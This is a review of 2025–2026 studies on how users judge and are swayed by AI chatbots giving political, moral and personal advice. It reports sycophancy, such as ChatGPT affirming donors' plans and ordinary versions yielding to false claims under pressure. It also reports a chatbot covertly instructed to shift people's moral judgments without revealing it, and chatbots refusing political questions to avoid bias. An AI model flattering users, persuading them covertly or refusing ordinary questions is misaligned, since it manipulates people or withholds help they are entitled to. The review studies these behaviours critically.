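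Raters approved less of answers to charged questions than of answers to neutral ones, especially when the answer was a model's default. The researchers did not establish why, but a model may look partisan if it accepts a loaded question's assumptions and dismissive if it corrects them. The raters were also reading replies to a stranger's question, and people might react more strongly to replies to their own.

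### What readers liked and disliked

Participants also explained what they liked or disliked about each answer, and the researchers sorted the explanations with a language model. Strong dislike was rare, at 8% of readings overall and 4% for balanced answers. Among people who disliked a default answer, 49% called it one-sided, 43% said it oversimplified the issue and 24% said it argued for a position instead of analysing the question. Fewer found it dehumanising that the answers applied cost-benefit reasoning to moral questions.

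Of those who disliked a balanced answer, 45% also called it one-sided, even though it gave each side a paragraph. Stray and colleagues cite the hostile media effect, the tendency of people with strong views to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. Other readers objected to the balance itself. One, responding to an answer on school vouchers, wrote that there were "not two sides of this coin" and that voucher supporters were simply wrong.

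Some people value a clear position. Among those who liked a default answer, 20% praised it for taking a reasoned stance and 29% praised its balance. A participant who read Grok's answer on gun control liked that it stated its view immediately and without softening it.

Only 16% of those who disliked a balanced answer mentioned a general distrust of AI, including suspicions about its owners and possible agenda. That is less than 1% of all readings of balanced answers. This suggests that people rarely think of a developer's motives when they read a neutral answer, but participants didn't know which company made the model, and nothing prompted them to think about it.

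### Official standards and accusations of bias

The July 2025 White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* required AI systems sold to the federal government to be "ideologically neutral". Companies also publish their own tests. OpenAI's sorts questions by political direction and by how charged they are. Anthropic has used standing instructions that tell its models to avoid subjective political questions, and Fisher and colleagues class such avoidance as a form of refusal.

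Stray and colleagues criticise the tests by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta because they consider only the US liberal–conservative divide, don't ask people to rate the answers, and don't define terms such as "balance" and "neutral" rigorously. The researchers are proposing a rival measure, but there is a real difference in aims. A company that tests only for bias could pass by having its chatbot refuse every political question. Under balanced approval, such a chatbot would do well only if both sides approved of refusals.

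Politicians and activists accuse chatbots of bias regardless of what tests find, and the accusations can reduce a chatbot's influence. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) studied 2,144 people in the United States who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. Each person discussed one such belief for three rounds with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had instructed to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

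Before the conversation, participants saw one of four screens:

- no information;
- a general warning that AI systems can be biased despite their developers' efforts;
- a warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the political party the participant opposed;
- the same warning with facts about donations and public statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

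Participants rated their agreement with the mistaken belief from 0 to 4 before and after talking to the chatbot. Agreement fell by 1.20 points among those who saw no information and by 0.86 among those who saw the warning about Altman, so the warning reduced the chatbot's effect by about 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). The share who completely abandoned the belief was 34.4% without information and 22.1% with the strongest warning.

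The warning about training data alone reduced persuasion by 23%, so the information about Altman added little. This gives little support to the idea that a developer's motives matter much to users who already think its product is biased. The general warning had no detectable effect on persuasion, so people apparently discounted the chatbot only when they thought it was biased against their own side.

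The strongest warning also led people to rate the chatbot as less persuasive (d = −0.31) and made them less willing to use AI again to challenge their opinions (d = −0.20). Their trust in AI chatbots to provide reliable information fell too, but by less (d = −0.10). One warning and a short conversation may not be enough to change the opinion of chatbots that people have formed by using them for other purposes.

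In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, warnings about flattery made people trust a chatbot less without detectably changing its influence. DiGiuseppe and Robison's result may differ because their chatbot contradicted users instead of agreeing with them. Distrusting a chatbot that contradicts them lets people keep the opinion they started with, whereas distrusting one that agrees with them means giving up a favourable verdict.

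The result is harder to apply to neutral answers, because the chatbot was arguing for a position and the questions were about economics. A balanced answer has no single conclusion for a suspicious reader to resist, although someone who expects bias might look for it in the choice of arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison found little sign that the warnings about the chatbot made participants more dismissive or less engaged. Participants who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more.

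## 2026: how users respond when an assistant disagrees with them

DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot disagreed with everyone it talked to, so their experiment shows how a warning affects people's responses to a chatbot that disagrees with them, but not how the disagreement affects trust. Measuring that requires a comparison with a chatbot that doesn't disagree.

### A chatbot that always took the other side

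Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, compared three chatbots based on GPT-3.5. Each of 83 students discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection with one of the chatbots for five to ten rounds. In every round, the balanced chatbot gave one argument for the student's view and one against it, the reinforcing chatbot agreed completely and added a supporting argument, and the opposing chatbot disagreed and gave a reason.

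Students then discussed the same question for about ten minutes with a person working for the researchers. This person disagreed with all of the students at first, then gradually moved towards a consensus. The students rated the chatbot afterwards.

| Chatbot | Trust (1 to 7) | Students who changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 5.49 | 31% (9 of 29) |
| Reinforcing | 5.17 | 33% (9 of 27) |
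| Opposing | 4.56 | 59% (16 of 27) |

The gap in trust between the balanced and opposing chatbots is large (d of about 1.3, calculated from the averages and standard deviations). The balanced and reinforcing chatbots did not differ detectably.

The trust questions included whether the chatbot's advice seemed objective, with no hidden agenda. A chatbot that always opposes the user isn't objective, so its low trust score may partly reflect good judgment by the students. But students trusted the reinforcing chatbot more, even though it was just as one-sided. The balanced chatbot had the highest average trust score despite giving a counterargument in every round, so students did not seem to mind counterarguments as long as they also heard some support.

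Fourteen students said the opposing chatbot had helped them prepare for the discussion, and eight of them mentioned its logic and good reasoning. Students from the opposing-chatbot group who liked the human they talked to next usually praised that person's reasoning, while those from the other two groups more often mentioned friendliness. Students who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot agreed with the human in 49% of exchanges, compared with 31% for those who had talked to the opposing chatbot.

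The figures on changed opinions need more caution. They include people who moved from a definite view to "not sure", and a third of students changed their opinion even after talking to a chatbot that agreed with everything they said. The difference between 59% and 31% was only just significant, and it would not have remained significant after the correction for multiple tests that Song and colleagues applied to some of their other results.

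Two students complained that the opposing chatbot changed its opinion. One found it unreliable because it had adopted her view after she questioned it once. Song and colleagues explain that the chatbot had to oppose whatever the student currently believed, so it switched sides when the student did. Three others found it pushy or rigid. A chatbot that disagrees by rule can provoke both complaints, because it won't accept a good argument and it abandons its own position for no apparent reason. Still, only five of the 27 students made either complaint, too few to explain the whole loss of trust.

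The topic was also fairly abstract. Song and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to questions tied to religion, politics or identity, and a question about how someone treated a friend is similarly personal.

### Chatbots that broke with the party line

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, studied disagreement on issues people cared about more. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans in the United States each chose a political issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They discussed it for up to four exchanges with GPT-4.1, which played a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them. For example, a Democrat who opposed tariffs might talk to a chatbot playing a Republican who opposed them too.

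People expect members of their own party to agree with them and members of the other party to disagree. Kim and colleagues predicted that conversations would reduce polarisation most when they went against these expectations. The researchers measured polarisation in feelings by asking participants to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100 and subtracting one rating from the other. Before the conversation, the average gap was 47.5 points.

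The table compares three of the groups with the fourth, whose chatbot played a member of their own party and agreed with them. Satisfaction is on a five-point scale. Elaboration is in standard deviations and is higher for longer and more developed replies.

| Chatbot's role | Gap in feelings | Trust in AI | Satisfaction | Elaboration of participants' replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | −0.495 | −0.80 | +0.38 |
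| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | −0.447 | −0.28 | +0.11 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | −0.255 | −0.71 | +0.53 |

Polarisation fell both among participants whose chatbot shared their party but disagreed with them and among those whose chatbot supported the other party but agreed with them. The first group felt colder towards their own party, while the second mostly felt warmer towards the other party. The reduction in the last row was no longer detectable when the researchers included only people who correctly recognised the chatbot's stance. Participants' own positions on the issues did not change detectably in any group.

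All three groups ended up trusting AI less than the fourth group did. Judging by the standard errors, the largest drop was about two-thirds of a standard deviation, considerably more than the effect of an AI label in the experiments on moral advice. Kim and colleagues describe this result as exploratory because they had not preregistered the trust measure.

Trust depended more on whether the chatbot's opinion matched its party than on whether it agreed with the participant. Disagreeing reduced trust in AI by 0.495 when the chatbot played a member of the participant's own party, but raised it by about 0.19 when it played an opponent. Averaged over the two parties, disagreement lowered trust by about 0.15, while a mismatch between the chatbot's party and its opinion lowered it by about 0.34. An opponent who agrees with everything may seem implausible, or seem to be telling people what they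 want to hear.

Participants rated chatbots with mismatched opinions as less accurate representatives of their parties, which suggests a less interesting explanation for the trust ratings. Before the conversation, the researchers had asked participants whether they trusted AI systems to represent fairly what someone thinks or says. If participants still had that question in mind when they rated their trust afterwards, they would give a Republican chatbot with Democratic opinions a low rating simply because it represented a Republican inaccurately.

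Unlike trust, satisfaction was lower when the chatbot disagreed, whichever party it represented. People seem to enjoy a conversation less when someone disagrees with them, while their trust seems to depend more on whether the disagreement makes sense coming from that source.

A developer who wanted to reduce political hostility this way would therefore have to accept less satisfied and less trusting users. The benefit was also short-lived, with no detectable difference between the groups' feelings about the parties at least a month later. Kim and colleagues expect lasting change to take repeated conversations, but people may not come back for conversations they find unpleasant.

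### Sharing a conclusion or sharing reasons

An adviser can agree with a person's conclusion for reasons the person rejects, or use the person's own values to argue for the opposite conclusion. Suppose Anna thinks she was right to leave Ruth out because it was the kindest thing to do. One chatbot might tell her that she was right because it was her weekend and she owed nobody an invitation. Another might tell her that she was wrong because kindness required talking to Ruth first.

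In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 121 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants first completed a questionnaire about their values, such as how much they cared about achievement or about the people close to them. They then read eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisers, and said which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

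In one dilemma, a person has to choose between attending a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a work presentation. The researchers assumed that the party better matched the values of a participant who ranks caring for others above achievement. The table summarises the three replies such a participant would see and shows how often participants chose each type of adviser across all eight dilemmas.

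| Adviser shares the participant's | Advice about the party | Chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons only | Stay at home, because caring for your friend also means not overextending yourself | 40% |
| Decision and reasons | Go, because being there shows that you care | 31% |
| Decision only | Go, because it shows competence and strengthens your reputation | 29% |

Park and colleagues conclude that people seeking advice may value alternatives that rest on their own values, but the result has a simpler explanation. Two of the three advisers recommended the same decision, so anyone who preferred it had two advisers to choose from, while anyone who preferred the other decision had only one. If participants ignored the advisers' reasons and preferred the unexpected decision 40% of the time, they would choose the adviser recommending it 40% of the time and each of the other two 30% of the time, which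 is almost exactly what Park and colleagues found.

This explanation is plausible because the values questionnaire can't establish what a person would decide. Someone who cares deeply about friends may still think the presentation matters more this time. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they measured alignment with people's values rather than with their decisions, so the adviser that seemed to disagree with people may often have agreed with what they would have decided.

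The fairest test of whether shared reasons matter is the comparison between the two advisers that recommended the same decision. Participants chose the one that shared their reasons only 1.9 percentage points more often, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### Choosing an adviser for a new task

Participants next considered new tasks, such as responding to an apology, dividing a charitable donation or screening job candidates. This time they couldn't see the advice before choosing which adviser, if any, to consult and which to allow to act for them. They also said whether they would let one draft a reply to a friend.

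On the new tasks, the adviser that shared only participants' reasons lost its lead, and no adviser was clearly ahead. Compared with the choices people had made while reading advice, the balance between that adviser and the one that shared both moved 12.9 points towards the one that shared both. One explanation is that people find unexpected advice interesting when they can read it and ignore it, but less welcome when they have to predict what an adviser will do. Myers and Everett's participants similarly preferred advisers that gave the same answer every time. But the tasks and the available information changed along with the adviser's role, so Park and colleagues don't attribute the shift to the greater control alone.

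People declined to consult any of the advisers in 12% of cases, to let any draft a message in 27%, and to let any act for them in 38%. Those with stronger preferences between the competing values were more likely to decline advice and drafts. An adviser that argues from a person's own values may therefore appeal least to people who are surest of those values.

### Whether people keep reasoning

The experiments can't show much about whether disagreement ends conversations early, because they set minimum or maximum conversation lengths. Song and colleagues required at least five rounds, Kim and colleagues allowed at most four exchanges, and *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* gave participants at most seven turns to discuss each policy.

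Kim and colleagues' participants wrote more elaborate replies to chatbots that disagreed with them and engaged with more of what the chatbots had written. Their replies contained fewer positive words but were not detectably ruder. The more elaborate replies are a sign of effort, though not necessarily of an open mind, since people also write more when they are defending themselves.

Evidence on whether people want to keep talking to an assistant that disagrees with them is mixed. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* found that 54.6% of 500 people chose to keep talking to the sycophantic AI, while the rest chose a neutral or challenging one. People who chose the challenging AI were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. Participants made this choice only minutes after the conversations, but it is better evidence than a rating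 because they had tried the alternatives.

A chatbot might keep its users while disagreeing with them if it is enthusiastic about the conversation. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures uncritical agreement, fawning and excitement separately. People's intention to use a chatbot was almost unrelated to how uncritically they thought it agreed with them (0.01 and 0.07 in two analyses, where 0 means no relationship). People who rated a chatbot as more excited intended to use it more (0.29 and 0.32), and those who rated it as more fawning intended to use it less (−0.18 and −0.23). These are associations between ratings, so they can't show that enthusiasm keeps users when a chatbot disagrees with them.

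Some users ask for disagreement. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes people who complained that ChatGPT didn't push back when they behaved badly, and that its feedback became meaningless because it would validate any position. Others valued the support. People who write about sycophancy have already noticed it, so their complaints don't show how most users would react to being challenged.

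The two experiments that compared opposing or critical chatbots with other kinds had different results on whether people change their minds. In Song and colleagues' experiment, students changed their opinions more often after a chatbot opposed them. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, people changed their opinions about equally often with every version of the chatbot, but those who talked to the objective version were more likely to become less confident in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary one. A short argument may be more likely to lower people's confidence than to make them change sides.

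### Reasons, concessions and holding firm

If a chatbot criticises Anna and she objects that Ruth left her out of something last year, the chatbot can explain why that doesn't excuse her. It can also concede that Ruth shares some blame but maintain that Anna should have spoken to Ruth beforehand, or it can drop its verdict. Users might trust it very differently in each case.

None of the experiments in this section compared reasoned disagreement with bare disagreement. Song and colleagues' opposing chatbot always gave an argument, and people still lost trust, though the arguments may have reduced the loss. On questions with a correct answer, *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that an assistant persuaded people who disagreed with it more often through a conversation than through a static hint. When participants had received feedback, assistants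 with a helpful record also persuaded more people than those with an unhelpful one. But persuasion isn't the same as trust, and Anna may never get feedback on whether a moral verdict was right.

Evidence on conceding is even thinner. The student who distrusted the chatbot for adopting her view was reacting to a complete reversal rather than a conceded point. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that sycophantic behaviour made users feel more aligned with the model, and that this effect was larger when the model was arguing for a position. The effect on how persuasive they found the model was not detectably larger in those cases. This suggests that agreeable behaviour can soften a disagreement, but testing flattery is a poor way to learn how users respond to honest concessions.

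*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* comes closest to testing how users respond to an assistant that holds its position. The researchers told the objective version of the assistant to judge claims on their merits, stay respectful, and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence or a valid reason to reconsider. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a wrong answer to a factual question. The objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the ordinary version and 8.7% for the most sycophantic one. Yet participants trusted the objective version less than the ordinary one. They were discussing opinions, so they could not see that the ordinary version would give in to false claims.

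This doesn't isolate the effect of firmness either, because the objective version was also less likely to agree initially. Nobody seems to have measured trust after randomly assigning people to a chatbot that concedes good points, one that never concedes, or one that gives in under pressure.

### Disagreement itself or the way it looks

Users may penalize an assistant for any disagreement, or only for disagreement that seems arbitrary. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* best supports the first possibility. The objective version of its chatbot was instructed to be respectful, reasonable and consistent, yet people rated it below the ordinary chatbot, even on respect. Either its replies were blunter than the instructions intended, or people can feel disrespected just because someone disagrees with them.

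The evidence that people mind arbitrary disagreement more than other disagreement comes mainly from Kim and colleagues' experiment, where agreement from an unlikely source reduced trust more than disagreement from a likely one. The high trust in Song and colleagues' balanced chatbot and the complaints about their opposing chatbot also fit this view. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* adds little evidence because its main result could occur even if people didn't care about reasons.

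Both explanations are probably partly right, for different ratings. Disagreement reliably makes a conversation less pleasant. Its effect on trust varies more, which suggests that trust also depends on why the chatbot seems to disagree. Chatbots instructed to oppose everyone are a poor test of this, because they disagree whether or not the user is wrong. Anna would have more reason to take criticism seriously from a chatbot that agreed or disagreed with her depending on what she had done. But she would need several conversations to notice this, and most of these experiments gave people only one.

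## 2026: whether credible advice changes judgment and behaviour

People can trust an assistant and still do what they had planned. In their lottery experiment, Maier and colleagues tested whether trust affects behaviour. Of the 572 participants, 423 decided how much of the £97 prize to give to the Against Malaria Foundation, and the rest served as advisors. Before deciding, 144 people talked to ChatGPT-5.5, 150 talked to a human advisor, and 129 received no advice. The researchers described the lottery to ChatGPT and told it to stay on topic, but didn't tell it to recommend a particular amount.

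### High ratings and similar donations

Participants rated ChatGPT well above the human advisors on almost every positive quality. Some rows of the table use different scales, so only the last column can be compared across rows.

| Rating | ChatGPT | Human advisor | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 5.82 | 4.45 | 0.98 |
| Trustworthy | 5.64 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Convincing | 5.01 | 3.45 | 0.91 |
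| Quality of the advice | 3.72 | 2.63 | 0.89 |
| Agreed with and reassured the participant | 5.68 | 4.81 | 0.63 |
| Changed the participant's mind | 2.92 | 2.43 | 0.27 |

Donations did not follow the same pattern as the ratings. People gave an average of £25.80 after talking to ChatGPT, £28.30 after talking to a human and £30.40 without advice, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

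A non-significant result can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. Maier and colleagues therefore calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. Here, one hypothesis was that two groups did not differ, and the other was that they did, with small differences more likely than large ones. A factor of 5 means the data are five times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second. By convention, a factor between 1 and 3 is weak evidence and one between 3 and 10 is moderate.

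The Bayes factors in favour of no difference were 5.92 for human advice against no advice, 5.21 for ChatGPT against human advice, and 2.37 for ChatGPT against no advice, so it is least certain that talking to ChatGPT left donations unchanged. Judging by the reported test statistic, the data are compatible with ChatGPT reducing the average donation by about £10 or raising it by about £1. The paper's title states that neither kind of advice "changes incentivised behaviour", but the data can't establish that.

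The comparison with unadvised people has another weakness, because only the two advice groups stated a provisional amount before their conversation. The others made just a final decision. Typing an amount might make people reluctant to change it, so any difference from the unadvised group could reflect this step as well as the advice.

### Why the higher ratings made no difference

Maier and colleagues think the explanation may be that ChatGPT and the human advisors made similar recommendations. When ChatGPT named an amount, it suggested £36.70 on average, and human advisors suggested £35.90. Participants who trusted ChatGPT more therefore received much the same advice as those who trusted their human advisor less.

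When the researchers put the donation decision directly to ChatGPT 20 times, it gave the full £97 to charity every time, which was quite different from what it recommended in conversation. They conclude that it adapted to the people it was advising, so a model's answers to isolated questions may be a poor guide to the advice it gives in conversation.

The chat logs support this. ChatGPT affirmed the participant's plan, openly or by building on it, in 87% of conversations, while human advisors did so in 47%. But human advisors challenged the plan in only 3% of conversations, and ChatGPT in none, so about half of the human conversations were "neutral or unrelated". The gap in sycophancy came mostly from human advisors who offered no opinion on the plan, some of whom may have been making little effort.

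Similar recommendations explain why the two advice groups gave similar amounts, but not why neither group differed from people without advice. The advice may have had only a small effect. Both kinds of advisor suggested about £6 more than unadvised people gave. If participants had moved 30% of the way towards the suggested amount, which is typical in research on advice, donations would have risen by less than £2, and the experiment was too small to detect such a change. ChatGPT also named an amount in only 64% of its conversations and human advisors in 33%, so many people had no figure to move towards.

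Participants also mostly kept to their plans. After adjusting for the type of advisor, their provisional amounts accounted for about 69% of the remaining variation in final donations (calculated from the reported statistics). Advisors who shared facts about the charity, named a preferred split or gave reasons did not detectably change people's amounts more than other advisors did.

Trust in ChatGPT correlated only weakly (0.17) with how much people thought it had changed their minds. For human advisors, the correlation was 0.42.

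### Doubts about the human advisors

All participants who talked to ChatGPT knew it was an AI, but 36% of those who talked to a person did not believe their advisor was human. Their doubts could have affected both the ratings and the donations. If some of them gave low ratings because they thought they were talking to a poor chatbot, the comparison exaggerates how much better ChatGPT seemed than a human.

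Maier and colleagues repeated their main analyses with only the participants who believed their advisor was human. Donations still did not differ detectably, and the large gaps in ratings remained, but three smaller gaps were no longer significant, including the one in how far the advice had changed people's minds. This check supports the findings on ratings more than the finding on donations, because excluding the doubters left only about 96 people in the human group and made differences harder to detect. The remaining participants were also no longer a random group, since people who received more thoughtful messages may have been more likely to believe their advisor was human.

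### Chatbots that argued for a moral theory

Other researchers gave the chatbot a side to argue for and did find that it influenced people. For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one rule-based and one utilitarian. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again, and two weeks after that they judged the dilemmas alone again.

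The researchers wanted to measure rule-based and utilitarian inclinations separately, because a simple count of answers treats an increase in one as a decrease in the other. They used a method called process dissociation. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act does more good than harm, so the two theories disagree. In the other half, the harm isn't worth it and both theories reject the act. The standard formulas are:

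utilitarian score = (share of acts rejected when the harm isn't worth it) − (share rejected when it is)

rule-based score = (share rejected when the harm is worth it) / (1 − utilitarian score)

Suppose someone rejects nine of the ten acts that aren't worth the harm and six of the ten that are. Their utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, and their rule-based score is 0.6/0.7 = 0.86. If they later reject only three of the worthwhile acts, their utilitarian score rises to 0.6 and their rule-based score falls to 0.75, so most of the change is in the utilitarian score. The rule-based formula divides by zero for anyone who always gives the utilitarian answer, and Lyu and colleagues excluded the few people who did.

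Each chatbot raised the score that matched its theory and had no detectable effect on the other. The table shows the difference between the two groups.

| Score | Gap after the conversations (d) | Gap two weeks later (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, higher with the rule-based chatbot | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian, higher with the utilitarian chatbot | 0.98 | 0.73 |

Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, though the gap in rule-based scores shrank by about 40%. They interpret the remaining gap as a sign that people had internalised the arguments. Memory could also explain part of it, since participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time and could have repeated the answers they gave after their conversations. New dilemmas at the last stage would have been a better test of internalisation.

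A second experiment, with 274 people in the United States, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with that group, people who talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher rule-based scores (d = 0.77), and those who talked to the utilitarian one had higher utilitarian scores (d = 0.67). Participants then rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, including legal abortion, gun restrictions, compulsory military service and mandatory vaccination.

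The researchers estimated how much the chatbots' influence on people's moral inclinations changed their support for these policies. The rule-based chatbot lowered people's intention to vote for all 11 policies through its effect on their rule-based scores. The utilitarian chatbot had no detectable effect of this kind. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who think in terms of rules are reluctant to endorse a change that might be wrong, whichever political side it comes from. The votes were hypothetical, and the estimates don't capture the chatbots' total effect, because the conversations could also have affected support in other ways.

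### Five-minute conversations

Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, studied much shorter conversations and hid the chatbot's aim. The 53 participants, recruited at the University of Hong Kong, each rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. One act was a manager promoting a relative who did her job badly. After rating four of the acts, participants discussed each one with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud and reading its replies. After rating the other four, they talked with a chatbot about neutral subjects, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs. They then rated each act again.

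The chatbot had instructions to make participants more lenient if their rating was above 5 and stricter if it was below 5, and never to reveal this.

| Acts | Before | After the conversation | 14 to 16 days later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

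Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for and had not returned to their earlier level two weeks later. According to the abstract, the effect also grew stronger over those two weeks, but the researchers' tests detected no change between the end of the conversation and the follow-up.

A more serious problem is that the chatbot always argued people towards the opposite end of the scale from their initial rating, and unusually high or low ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate the same thing again. Teng and colleagues checked for this by separating the acts participants had not discussed into those with high and low initial ratings. Neither set changed detectably during the session, which suggests that the immediate effect was real. But by the follow-up, the high ratings had fallen without any persuasion, which narrowed the difference between persuaded and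 unpersuaded ratings. The experiment therefore gives better evidence for a short-term effect than for a lasting one.

Participants may also have changed their ratings because they spent five minutes thinking about the act, whichever side the chatbot took. A chatbot that discussed the same act without trying to persuade them would have helped separate these explanations.

The chatbot had a small and inconsistent effect on how much punishment people wanted. When it argued for leniency, punishment ratings did not change detectably, so people could come to see an act as less wrong without wanting to punish it less.

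Participants rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and convincing, so covert persuasion did not make the chatbot detectably less appealing. Teng and colleagues conclude from these ratings that participants were unaware of the chatbot's influence. But the researchers did not ask participants whether they had noticed an attempt to persuade them, and someone can notice such an attempt and still like the person making it.

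### Going along with an AI's answer

Conformity is the tendency to adjust one's answers to those of others. Solomon Asch studied it in the 1950s by surrounding a participant with actors who all gave the same wrong answer. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, adapted his method to morality. Their 165 participants in Russia judged 18 dilemmas of the trolley type. Some answered alone, and others did so after hearing one of three sources:

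- six actors on a video call, who all gave the same answer;
- a robotic voice that gave only an answer;
- the same voice with a sentence or two of moral reasoning.

An assistant played a recorded voice that participants believed was an AI. In 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers scripted answers that went against what people usually think.

Venerina and colleagues report that the voice with reasons influenced people about as much as the six actors did (d = 0.22 between them, not significant), and clearly more than the voice without reasons (d = 0.80). With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between the actors and the voice with reasons.

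Their measure is also hard to interpret, because they describe it as the distance between a participant's answers and those of people who answered alone, yet they count a smaller distance as more conformity. Taken literally, that would reverse the result. Their interpretation makes sense only if they measured distance from the scripted answers. Interviews with some of the participants fit that interpretation, since people who heard no reasons tended to dismiss the AI as poorly trained, while those who heard reasons described it as rational and well informed about ethics.

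Participants answered aloud and also on a private form. Among those who faced the actors, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% among those who heard the AI voice give reasons and 0.8% among those who heard it without reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people only pretended to agree with the human majority but changed their minds after hearing the AI's reasons. The mismatch in the human group is good evidence of pretence. But people who ignored the AI would also give the same answer both times, and the group that heard no reasons was the most consistent, so consistent answers don't prove that the AI persuaded anyone.

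The finding that giving reasons helps conflicts with the earlier trolley experiments, in which readers followed ChatGPT's verdicts as readily without reasons as with them. People may come to doubt a source that gives one surprising answer after another without explanation, but readers of a single verdict see no such pattern.

### The same influence from humans and AI

Wolff's (2026) dissertation, *What Should (A)I Do?*, includes four studies of whether moral advice has more influence when it comes from a person. In the first, 1,168 people, mostly German students, considered nine dilemmas. Wolff had ChatGPT write the advice, with brief reasons, and attributed it either to ChatGPT or to a moral expert. Advice to follow a moral rule made people more likely to do so, but utilitarian advice had little effect. The stated source made no meaningful difference.

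In the other studies, altruistic and selfish advice both influenced decisions about everyday dilemmas. When participants saw advice from both an AI and a human, they mostly followed it if the two agreed. If the two disagreed, participants chose based on the content of the advice and how helpful it seemed, not who gave it. When people had already decided, advice against their decision made them more likely to change it, and the effects were again similar for AI and human advisors.

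Wolff concludes that people use both kinds of advice as a shortcut to avoid thinking a dilemma through. The studies are better evidence that people use the two kinds similarly than that they use them as a shortcut, because people who carefully weighed the reasons would also ignore the source and follow the advice they found more helpful. Researchers could test for a shortcut by giving people good and bad reasons for the same recommendation, since people taking a shortcut should follow it about equally in both cases.

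People show a similar gap between what they say about AI and how they respond to it when they make investment decisions. Andreas Kappes and colleagues at City St George's, University of London, ran three experiments with more than 1,250 people, according to news reports from Ракурс (*Неприязнь к искусственному интеллекту не уменьшает его влияния на людей*) and HeadTopics (*ロンドン大学シティ研究*). Participants first said whether they preferred advice from a human or an AI. They then made an investment decision, received a recommendation from a randomly assigned advisor, and could change their decision before winning or losing real money.

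Most participants preferred human advice, particularly those who distrusted AI. But AI and human recommendations changed their decisions by about the same amount, even among those who distrusted AI. An earlier conference poster by Musso and Kappes (2023) describes two similar experiments, one in which 138 people made investments over 32 rounds and another in which 578 people did so over 26. Repeated rounds let people see how earlier recommendations turned out, which they can't do with most moral advice.

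The effects of human and AI advice sometimes differ. Maier and colleagues cite an experiment by Leib and colleagues (2024) in which advice promoting dishonesty made people more dishonest whether it came from a human or an AI. But they also cite Babin and Chauhan (2026), who found that people in economic games preferred human advice and behaved more generously after receiving it than after receiving AI advice.

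Advice about people's own lives is harder to study, because researchers can't assign participants a real dispute with a friend. Maier and colleagues cite *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being* (Luettgau et al., 2025) for the finding that many people report following a chatbot's personal advice. But people can follow advice without being changed by it. If a chatbot tells Anna to make the apology she was already planning, she can truthfully report that she followed its advice.

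### What may explain the different results

The main experiments differed in what the advisor did and whether people's choices had consequences for them.

| Experiment | What the AI advisor did | Money at stake | Detectable influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maier and colleagues | Discussed a donation with no assigned side | Yes | No |
| Lyu and colleagues | Argued for one moral theory | No | Yes, still present after two weeks |
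| Teng and colleagues | Argued against the person's rating | No | Yes, but the lasting part is less certain |
| Venerina and colleagues | Gave scripted, unpopular answers | No | Yes, when it gave reasons |
| Wolff, Study 1 | Recommended one option with reasons | No | Yes for rule-based advice, little for utilitarian advice |
| Kappes and colleagues | Recommended an investment | Yes | Yes |

Financial stakes alone can't explain the results. Agreeing to a larger donation may cost real money, unlike agreeing with a chatbot about an imaginary trolley, but the investors also had money at stake and still followed advice. They wanted to make money and didn't know which investment would do it, so a recommendation could help. Someone deciding how much to give away has to weigh their own interests against other people's, and a chatbot's opinion may seem less relevant to that.

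Advice can do harm even when a choice has a correct answer. In an experiment described in a University of Bayreuth press release (2026), participants earned more if they chose the better of two investment providers. An AI chatbot helped them only when the researchers had it recommend the better provider.

The strength of people's existing views may matter too. Teng and colleagues chose acts that a pilot group had rated as moderately immoral, which left room for ratings to change in both directions. Maier and colleagues' participants had a definite amount in mind before they started talking, and that amount predicted their final decision well. But Wolff's participants often abandoned decisions they had already made when the advice opposed them.

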